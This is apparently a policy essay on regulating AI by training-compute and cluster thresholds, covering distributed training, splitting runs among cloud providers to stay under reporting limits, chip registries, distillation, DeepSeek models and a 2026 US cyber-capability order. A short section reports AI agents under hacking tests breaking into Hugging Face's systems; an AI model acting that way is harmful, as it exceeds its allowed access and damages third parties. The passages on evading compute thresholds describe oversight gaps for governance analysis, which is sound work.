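The limit on unmonitored training would affect these users more than the register would. On the treaty's assumptions, 10^22 FLOP takes about 2,800 H100-hours, which would cost roughly $5,000 at Heim and Koessler's optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour. A doctoral student could therefore need written approval from two governments to run an experiment of that size.

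### Training one model at several sites

A site threshold limits training only if developers cannot easily combine many small sites. Until recently they could not, because ordinary internet connections are too slow to link the chips. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes the chips as updating each other several times a second.

Distributed training reduces how often the sites need to communicate. Each site starts with an identical copy of the model and trains it on different data for many steps. The sites then exchange the changes they have made, average them, and continue from the result:

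new value = old value + average change

Suppose one of the model's parameters starts at 0.50. After 100 steps, three sites have changed it to 0.53, 0.56 and 0.59. The changes of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09 average 0.06, so all three sites set the parameter to 0.56 and start the next 100 steps. The sites exchange data once every 100 steps instead of after every step.

The copies diverge while they train separately. If two copies have reached different good solutions, their average can be worse than either, so the developer may need more computation to get an equally good model. The extra computation tends to grow with the number of copies and the time between exchanges.

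Developers can also shrink each exchange. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a model trained over ordinary internet connections in which each participant sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. Each change took 14 bits, including its position, instead of the usual 32. This reduced the data by a factor of:

(4,096 ÷ 64) × (32 ÷ 14) ≈ 146

The participants saved most of what they left out and added it to later exchanges. They also exchanged changes only once every 30 steps, so they sent less than 1/4,000 of the data they would have sent by sharing every change after every step.

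### The largest runs so far

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two earlier models trained over the internet, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, and two trained in ordinary clusters. The compute figures below use the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Where trained | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | MMLU |
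|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 67.1% |
| K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 65.6% |

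Covenant-72B is a big improvement on earlier models trained over the internet and roughly matches the two trained on ordinary clusters, although it did worse than both on some common-sense tests. The comparison is not controlled, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in their data and training methods. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, and developers have since learned to choose better training data, which could hide any drop in performance caused by training over the internet.

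Covenant-72B's training compute was roughly a twentieth of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold and a two-hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law, but nearly half the amount at which the proposed treaty would ban training. It was the largest run of its kind when Lidin and colleagues published their results in March 2026, and researchers still cited it as the largest that May.

INTELLECT-1 dates from late 2024, so the record grew about eightfold in 16 months, or nearly fivefold a year. Pistillo and colleagues report similar growth for leading models, at four- to fivefold a year, so internet training has not clearly been catching up. If the trend continued, the record would reach 10^25 FLOP in early 2028 and 10^26 in 2029. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, though, and a single well-funded project could change it.

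None of these projects was designed to avoid a regulator. The organisers published their methods and results, and anyone with suitable equipment could join Covenant-72B. Each participant needed at least eight B200s, equal to about 18 H100s, and so would have had to register under the treaty. INTELLECT-1 used up to 14 groups of eight H100s, or 112 in total. Each group alone would have been below the limit, but the treaty would count them all as one cluster because they trained a model together. The definition therefore already covers distributed training, but the sites are difficult to find.

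Rahman (2026) concludes from a simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a determined developer could exceed every existing compute threshold using only unregistered sites, but the simulation extrapolates far beyond any published experiment. Rahman also works at MIRI, so the criticism comes from a colleague who shares the proposal's aims.

The shortage of electricity in any one place gives the largest AI companies a different reason to use several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across more than one data centre. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) adds that Microsoft and Google are building linked gigawatt-scale data centres that could train one model together. A regulator could easily spot sites of that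 size. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* forecasts that developers will probably build multi-gigawatt sites before they rely on spreading a training run over long distances.

### Splitting a job among cloud providers

A developer can also divide a run without owning any chips, by renting from several cloud providers. This is a form of compute structuring, which means splitting or modifying a computing job to avoid regulation, and is named after the offence of structuring cash deposits. The developer can have each provider continue the training where the last one stopped, or use them all at once through distributed training.

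Suppose a law requires cloud providers to report any customer that uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model. A customer uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP at each of three providers, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25. Each provider has accurate records of its own share, which is below the threshold, but doesn't know about the other two, so none of them reports the customer. The US rule on linked data centres leaves a similar gap.

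Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could detect most such splitting if they combined their records. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host the training of a leading model. Providers already record the chip-hours they bill for and how much data moves in and out. They would also have to verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to each other or to a regulator. Seferis and Fist say this reporting exists only in part, and expect the main obstacle to be political, since the United States, the EU and China would all have to cooperate.

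A training run split among providers is easier to detect when there are few of them. If a customer divides a 10^25 FLOP run among nine companies, at least one must do at least a ninth of the work, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If each provider had to report customers who reached 10^24 FLOP, the regulator would receive at least one report and could then ask the other eight about the same customer. With 100 providers, the customer could give each one only 10^23 FLOP of work, and the reporting threshold would have to fall below that.

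Distributed training could weaken this method, because companies too small to host a whole run could each host part of one. The method would also work only if the customer used the same identity everywhere or the regulator connected the customer's subsidiaries.

Seferis and Fist aim to make a hidden run take three years or more, compared with the about 100 days a developer normally takes to train a leading model, so that the hidden run's model would be out of date by the time it was finished. They do not claim that regulators could make structuring impossible.

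Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers it practical to use providers' existing billing records now, and to set up shared customer checks fairly soon. In tests on cooperative systems, software has identified AI training from a cluster's power, network and chip activity with 95% accuracy. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested this software against customers who disguise their work. The software is also less accurate when a job runs across several providers.

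To share records, providers would have to disclose information about lawful customers. A drug company may not want its competitors, or a foreign government, to know how much computing it rents. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing names with coded identifiers, so a regulator could match jobs without at first seeing who ran them.

### A limit on memory

Scher and colleagues originally defined a large cluster only by its computing power. Rahman recommended adding a limit on memory, and a later version of the treaty includes one. A cluster now counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 H100s or if its AI chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of memory, the total for 16 H100s.

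Memory matters because in the simplest form of distributed training, each site holds a complete copy of the model. A model with 72 billion parameters takes about 144 GB to store with 16-bit numbers, and several times more during training, because the chips must also store recent changes to each parameter. A memory limit therefore restricts the size of model that an unregistered site can train by itself. Limiting only speed would not achieve this, because some chips have much more memory than others of the same speed.

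Developers could still spread a single copy of the model over several sites, but this requires much more communication and is less efficient. Rahman expects evasion under the limit to be more expensive and to need more sites and staff, but to remain possible.

The burden on lawful users appears small. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, half the limit. Rahman would count only the fast type of memory found on specialised AI chips, so that film studios with many ordinary graphics cards could stay off the register. The treaty's definition uses the broader term "accelerator memory", which might include those cards. A studio with 60 cards of 24 GB each would have 1,440 GB and could then have to join a register meant for AI laboratories.

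If a memory limit were not enough, governments could lower the site threshold. Scher and colleagues mention a possible threshold of eight H100-equivalents. Barnett warns that a lower threshold would make tracking harder and more intrusive, because inspectors would have to look for smaller sites in more places.

### Registering chips instead of sites

Another approach is to register the chips themselves, recording who owns each one and requiring owners to report when they sell, move or scrap it. The chips would stay on the registry even if a developer split a cluster into smaller ones. Distributed training is also less efficient, so the developer would need more chips in total, and these would be harder to get if nearly all chips were registered.

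New chips would be easier to register than existing ones. A handful of factories make almost all advanced chips, so officials could record them before they reach a customer. The treaty would have inspectors track chips from the factory to a declared site, and halt production wherever they could not.

Chips already in use are harder to track, especially smuggled ones with no reliable sales records. Barnett adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips, or refuse to let rivals inspect those in military data centres. The treaty would not require owners to register every loose chip, and would only ask states to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales. Scher and colleagues think few H100-class chips would remain unaccounted for once states had registered their clusters.

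Future chips might be able to prove where they are. A server at a known location would send a chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the delay gives a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres from that server. This could show that a chip registered in Virginia was not in Shanghai, though it wouldn't give the chip's address. Using several servers could narrow the area further.

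Today's chips do not have this feature, and Rahman doubts that manufacturers could add it to many of those already sold. A meter on each chip that counted its operations would be even more useful but would take longer to arrive. Ansari cites estimates that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. If algorithms improved threefold a year throughout that time, the 16-chip threshold would be obsolete before the meters were common.

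### Whistleblowers and inspectors

Whistleblower programmes would need no new hardware. A developer that runs many small sites needs people to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of them might report the developer. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties their reports lead to. The US Senate has passed a bill to create similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports, and Rahman suggests extending such rewards to reports of unauthorised training.

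Rewards for whistleblowers would probably work better against companies than against governments. An engineer in a secret state programme may have no safe way to contact a foreign authority, and could face prison or worse for trying. Rahman rates whistleblowing as highly effective against private developers but weak against states.

The treaty would also allow challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. The United States and Russia accepted up to 18 on-site inspections a year under their last nuclear arms treaty, New START, so even rivals can agree to inspections. However, missile bases are few and large, whereas a cluster of 16 chips could be in any office building. If just 1% of the world's H100s were in clusters of 50, the register would gain 200 sites for every million H100s in the world. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors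 a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities worldwide.

Rahman rates registries, memory limits and inspections as a low burden on everyone else, and whistleblower programmes as a very low one. This seems fair for each measure alone. But the treaty would combine them with foreign approval of modest training runs and limits on what researchers may study, and these would heavily burden many people who pose no danger.

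### Is computing too general to govern?

Ansari discusses an objection from Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, that AI is just distributed computing, which is too general to govern as though it were one dangerous product. The same chips can forecast weather, design drugs or train a chatbot, so a government that wanted to control AI would have to control a lot of ordinary computing.

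Parts of the treaty support this objection. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no sharp line separates AI chips from others, and their definition includes hardware designed for other purposes that could be used for AI. They also warn that if training methods kept improving, ordinary consumer computers could eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

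In a related criticism, Hyperdimensional predicts that attempts to control AI development will drive much of it out of sight, as happened with the war on drugs, and leave governments with less control than before. With a published threshold, anyone who wants to avoid checks also knows how small to make each part of a job.

Strict limits would have other drawbacks. Kryś and colleagues say that letting many people pool their computers could reduce the control a few large companies have over AI. Hospitals or businesses could also help train a model without sharing their private data. The treaty would require approval for such projects above 10^22 FLOP and ban them above 10^24.

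Scher and colleagues concede most of these drawbacks. They say the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, expose some confidential information and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. But they argue that these drawbacks are worth accepting if there is even a 10% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, and that a private company that controlled superintelligence would threaten freedom more than inspectors would.

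They also argue that governments should act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once people had copied such a model, a limit on training would come too late, and governments would have to monitor even smaller clusters to stop its use. Mueller's objection would then be much stronger, because the hardware to be monitored would be more common.

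At present the objection is weak for the largest sites. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips is expensive, specialised and easy to find, and a government can regulate it without interfering with ordinary computing. The objection is much stronger at 16 chips, where the register would include university departments and single servers. A register at that threshold would also work only alongside restrictions on research.

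The number 16 also depends on the rest of the treaty. A government that wanted to know who could train a leading model, but did not want to ban training at 10^24 FLOP, could start with a much higher threshold. Kryś and colleagues expect companies with vast numbers of chips to stay ahead even if distributed training improves. Scher and colleagues themselves discuss starting with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents, then moving to those above 10,000. They worry that a gradual approach would give states time to hide smaller clusters, but it would also let inspectors gain experience at the sites they can find.

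## How well training compute tracks risk

A government that sets a threshold, whether at 16 chips or at 10^26 operations, assumes that more computation tends to produce more dangerous models. There is good evidence that more computation produces more capable models, at least when one company trains them by similar methods at about the same time. The relationship is much weaker across models from different companies and different years, and a legal threshold has to apply to all of them.

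The eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, offer an unusually clean test of how compute affects scores. They came out within eight months, so Meta's methods probably changed little, and the differences in their scores should mostly reflect compute. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by the newsletter author tmychow, extended the trend in those scores to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. GPT-4.5 scored at least as well as the trend predicted.

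The link between capability and danger is harder to measure. Heim and Koessler point out that harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions can cope with an attack. A more capable model may even fail less often, because it makes fewer mistakes and is harder to trick, but people also rely on it for more important things. Heim and Koessler say nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

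### DeepSeek's models and the EU threshold

DeepSeek's V3, which the company trained on 2,048 H800s in late 2024, took about a third of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. It is a "mixture of experts", a design that divides most of the model into many small parts and sends each token through a few of them. In V3, each token goes through one part that all tokens share and 8 of the other 256. If V3 had used all its parameters on every token, the same training would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

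Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out five months before V3 and, unlike V3, uses all its parameters. By the same formula, training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, eleven times as much as V3. Willison, in *DeepSeek v3*, finds the same ratio in chip-hours, 30.8 million against 2.8 million. Llama was far above the EU threshold and V3 was below it, yet V3 was the better model by DeepSeek's own figures. It scored 59% on a set of very hard science questions, against Llama's 51%, and fixed 42% of a set of real software faults, against Llama's 24.5%.

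Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* finds no evidence for the suspicion that DeepSeek understated its costs. The chips DeepSeek described could have performed over four times the reported number of operations in the 55 days the training took, so the reported number is easy to believe.

R1, released in January 2025, is V3 with further training by reinforcement learning. The model attempted problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, software marked the answers, and training made the better answers more likely. Epoch AI estimates that the model wrote about 2.1 trillion tokens of attempts in the main stage:

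2.1 trillion × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

The multiplier is 8 instead of the usual 6 because V3's design needs about 4 operations per parameter to generate each token of a long answer and another 4 to train on it. DeepSeek did not publish the number of attempts, so the true figure could be half as large. Including this training, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Its guess for OpenAI's o1, which it calls speculative, is ten times higher. The two models performed about equally well, with o1 ahead on 6 of the 11 tests for which DeepSeek reported both scores.

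By 2026, the largest open models had reached the EU threshold or come very close. The table uses figures from DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and from *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which describes the design of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Pretraining compute | Share of EU threshold |
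|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 365% |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 billion | Unknown | Above 10^25 if it used more than 16 trillion tokens | Unknown |

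V4-Pro's pretraining used 3% less compute than the threshold. The EU also counts later training, which for R1 used nearly 20% as much compute as pretraining, so V4-Pro has probably crossed the threshold. But DeepSeek did part of V4's later training on separate specialist models, for subjects such as mathematics and programming, and then combined their skills in one model through distillation. The Commission's rules are unclear when the same company trains both the specialists and the model that learns from them, so the specialists' training might not count. One model this close to a threshold does not show that its developer was aiming for it, since economists need many cases to detect bunching around a threshold.

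DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the leading models by three to six months in reasoning. It based this on a comparison with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. V4-Flash is a harder case for a compute threshold because training it took only a quarter of 10^25 FLOP, yet DeepSeek reports that it roughly matches GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tests, although it knows fewer facts and does worse on complicated tasks. These are DeepSeek's claims about its own models and may well overstate their performance.

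### Threefold a year

Part of the difference between V3 and Llama comes from better methods, which other developers can copy. If such methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP could have an equally capable successor two years later for:

10^25 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress, not evasion. A developer that used less compute without better methods would get a worse model. The effect on a fixed threshold is the same whether this counts as progress or evasion.

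Threefold is the lowest of the published estimates that Barnett cites, and sixtyfold is the highest. The next table shows how much the choice of rate matters, with a tenfold rate added as an illustration.

| Yearly reduction | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Tenfold | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^22 |
| Sixtyfold | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

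The highest rate, a sixtyfold gain a year, can hardly last for long, because by the third year a single H100 could train what had once been a leading model in about 32 hours. That rate may describe a short period or a particular kind of task. Comparing two models doesn't reliably settle the rate either. V3 needed an eleventh of Llama's compute only five months later, but the two companies made very different design choices, and Meta could have built a more efficient model in 2024 than it did. Some methods also save more in large training runs than in small ones, as Epoch AI notes, so there may be no single rate.

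Even at the lowest rate, a threefold fall each year, an EU threshold that started at 10^25 in mid-2024 would have dropped to about 1.1 × 10^24 by mid-2026. Both V4 models would have been above it, but so would many others, because a run of that size costs less than $1 million at Heim and Koessler's optimistic rental price. Lowering the threshold to keep up with better methods therefore removes one of its advantages, which is that it exempts small firms.

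### Learning from a larger model's answers

Distillation can cut the compute needed much faster, though for a narrower set of skills. A teacher model writes out its reasoning and answers to many problems, and a student model trains on this text until it produces similar reasoning. The student doesn't have to find good methods by trial and error, which is the part that takes the most compute.

DeepSeek did this with R1 as the teacher and several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models as students. Epoch AI compares the results on AIME and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA, the hard science questions:

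| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

About 4 billion tokens of the teacher's answers are enough for this kind of distillation. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on that much text takes 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion, or about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, and generating the answers takes a similar amount. Together they come to less than a five-thousandth of the EU threshold. Alibaba had already used far more compute to train the Qwen model, but the step that added most of the reasoning ability adds very little to the total.

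The smallest student model kept most of R1's skill on MATH but scored only a little better than random guessing on GPQA, a test with four answer choices per question. Distillation seems to pass on methods of reasoning more easily than knowledge. If that is generally true, dangers that depend on broad scientific knowledge would remain limited to larger models for longer than the MATH scores suggest.

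Epoch AI thinks distillation probably reduces the compute needed for abilities across many kinds of task by a factor of several, but less than ten. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on the savings from distillation. It would also be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same broad abilities. Student models may also do well on the tests their developers had in mind but worse on other tasks.

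A developer can train a model on the answers of another company's model without that company's cooperation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens that way. A company can make such training harder by restricting who uses its best model.

### GPT-5 and the move to later training

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each new GPT. If that pattern had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though it does better at many useful tasks, such as programming.

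Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. They then found that adding reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used for R1, if done well, could give the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company could cut its pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on later training.

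OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, and would presumably have got an even better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, suitable training problems and spare computing power for experiments, while competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in programming.

GPT-5 may still have been above the EU threshold of 10^25. GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, so if GPT-5 used a tenth of GPT-4.5's, it would be around GPT-4's level, which is above 10^25 according to outside estimates. It would also be below 10^26, the threshold in California's law. California would still list OpenAI as a developer because of GPT-4.5, which is an advantage of listing companies rather than models.

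Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. Compute for the training that follows pretraining was growing about tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1% of pretraining compute catches up in about eight months. After that, it can grow only as fast as total training compute, which grows about fourfold a year according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute to train than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in September 2026, but it doesn't normally publish training compute totals, so outsiders can't easily check the prediction.

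The models that came out of this later training also rely more on inference compute, which the training total doesn't include, because they write long passages of working before they answer. DeepSeek found that V4-Flash could match the larger V4-Pro on reasoning tests when it was allowed to do more working. The compute needed for long working is also falling. With a million tokens of context, V4-Flash needs only 10% as many operations for each new token as V3.2, an earlier DeepSeek model. *Beyond Training* adds that developers can make a modest model much more capable, also without adding to the training total, by giving it tools, a memory and the ability to act repeatedly without supervision.

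### Biological models

Executive Order 14110 set its threshold for biological models at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold. The concern was that such a model might help somebody design a dangerous virus or toxin. The order did not explain how its drafters chose the number.

A few models have passed the threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Heim and Koessler knew of one estimate above it by July 2024. ESM3 is a protein model released that June, and its developers say training the largest version took about 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

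Heim and Koessler were unsure whether the 10^23 FLOP threshold for biological models made sense. Researchers have studied how these models' abilities grow with compute much less closely than they have for general models. Data quality also matters much more for specialised tools, such as those that predict protein shapes, than it does for chatbots. These tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so far more people can build them. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000, and a university with 100 H100s could do that much computation in a month.

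Training compute also does not indicate which organisms a model has learned about. The developers of Evo 2, a 2025 model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants as a precaution. This probably reduced the hazard far more than it reduced the compute. A model trained on a small collection of dangerous viruses could be more worrying than Evo 2 and still use well under 10^23 operations.

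A separate threshold for biological models was a reasonable way to find out who was training large ones, since the general threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed them all. There was little support for using it as a measure of hazard. Asking developers what was in their training data would have fitted the concern better, and they could have answered just as early.

### A breach during testing

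In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs, without a person approving each one.

The harm that agents can do in a test depends on what they can reach and how well the developer has isolated them. Testing does not change the amount of compute used to train the underlying model. EU rules sensibly exclude evaluations from the compute total, so that developers do not move closer to a threshold by testing more carefully.

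A compute threshold could still have helped indirectly. EU developers have to notify the Commission before a large training run starts, so a regulator would know that a powerful model was coming and could ask how the company planned to test it. But the regulator could not tell from the training compute whether the test was safe.

A training compute total omits testing and many other activities. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* uses figures released when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public. It finds that companies use most of their research compute on experiments and other work before the run that produces the finished model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports the same for OpenAI in 2024.

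### Large runs that pose little danger

A compute threshold can also list models that do not need attention. According to Heim and Koessler, Inflection-2 was the first model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported using more than 10^25 FLOP, and they mention no other such report by July 2024. Inflection-2 was not the most capable model of its time. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times the training compute of GPT-4, but Epoch AI notes that it did not clearly outperform the best competing models. Epoch AI also suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size.

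This error grows as computing gets cheaper. The number of operations a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, so a training run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about $3.5 million in 2026. The largest runs have also grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, if the largest run is ten times the threshold today, it will be 160 times the threshold in two years, and many unremarkable models could fall between the threshold and the largest run.

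*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date would add only about 14 to 16 models a year, which would be much easier for a regulator to handle. But it would stop covering older models as competitors trained larger ones, even though the older models would be no safer than before.

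### What a first filter can miss

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made one of the best-known cases against compute thresholds in 2024. According to *Beyond Training*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds do not account for what people do with a model after training.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) challenges the assumption behind nearly all of these laws, that larger pretraining runs drive progress. The need for large runs kept the number of leading developers small and easy to watch. If progress comes from elsewhere, many more companies could reach the frontier, and regulators would need more than a general sense of which ones matter. Caputo expected a shortage of text to slow pretraining. Leading models were using about 15 trillion of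 the world's estimated 300 trillion tokens of usable text. DeepSeek has since trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion, so the shortage had not stopped pretraining from growing by 2026, though other ways of improving a model have clearly become more important.

Defenders of thresholds usually reply that a threshold only has to find the models worth testing. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after the veto of SB 1047, proposes testing every model above a threshold for dangerous abilities and restricting only those that have them. Without a threshold, regulators would have to require thousands of expensive tests on models that almost certainly pose no danger, and start-ups could not afford them.

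This answers the complaint about large, harmless runs, because their developers only have to pay for some tests and, in the EU, can argue for removal from the list. It also answers the objection about GPT-5 if the threshold is 10^25, though perhaps not if it is 10^26. In the Hugging Face breach, regulators lacked a rule about how to run the test, and finding the model was not the difficulty.

V3, V4-Flash and the distilled models are harder cases for a compute threshold used as a first filter, because testing will clear a harmless model that the threshold caught, but nobody tests a dangerous one that it missed. The US chemical programme could go back to 889 facilities it had left off its high-risk list, because they had crossed a threshold and it had their forms on file. A regulator could not do the same with developers below a compute threshold, because they file nothing.

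Transformer defends the threshold as a way to catch a dangerous ability when it first appears. DeepSeek's models fit that narrower aim fairly well. They trail the leading models by some months, so a regulator that tested those leaders would probably see a new ability there first. The warning would be short; Epoch AI expects frontier abilities to be widely available in less than a year, through open models that run on a personal computer. Transformer deliberately leaves aside what to do about those smaller models.

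The defence of compute thresholds is weakest for specialised biological models. Their dangerous abilities might never appear first in a large general model, so testing the largest models might give no warning of them.

Transformer suggests two ways to cover models that become more capable with less training. One is to count later training and inference compute as well. The other is to add a clause, as some versions of SB 1047 did, covering any model about as capable as those above the threshold. Transformer itself calls the clause "a bit of a fudge". The clause would cover V3 and perhaps V4-Flash, but only if somebody had already tested them.

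## The 2026 US order that selects models by tested capability

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, selects models by how good they are at hacking. It has no threshold for training compute or cluster size.

Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* treats the order as a response to Mythos and similar models. An early draft would have made government review mandatory, and a later one provided for 90 days of access. The final version is voluntary and provides for up to 30 days.

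### What the order sets up

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether a model has reached it after consulting White House and cyber-security officials.

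The order's wording doesn't make clear whether the director sets the threshold or judges each model. Tom's Hardware reads it as setting the threshold, while Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump’s new AI executive order* reads it as judging each model. The power probably covers both. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that this power belongs to an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

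The second is a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, whose early access is meant to strengthen critical infrastructure

The 30 days run up to the release to partners, so the public may have to wait longer.

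The order also states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Just Security argues that the administration would have needed a statute to impose either lawfully, and the order does not invoke one. By contrast, President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to require reports.

Designation is involuntary. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may never hear about it, because the agency shares results only "as appropriate". The NSA could test a commercial model by buying access or an open one by downloading it, but the order gives it no power to demand an unreleased model.

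The tests also cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

### What was in place by December 2026

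A White House official told Semafor that the framework was finished by the 1 August deadline. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials presented it to companies on 4 August and that the White House had no plans to publish it. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). The public and much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covered, where the thresholds were set or who the trusted partners would be.

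In late August coverage of the programme, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The NSA may have designated several models or none.

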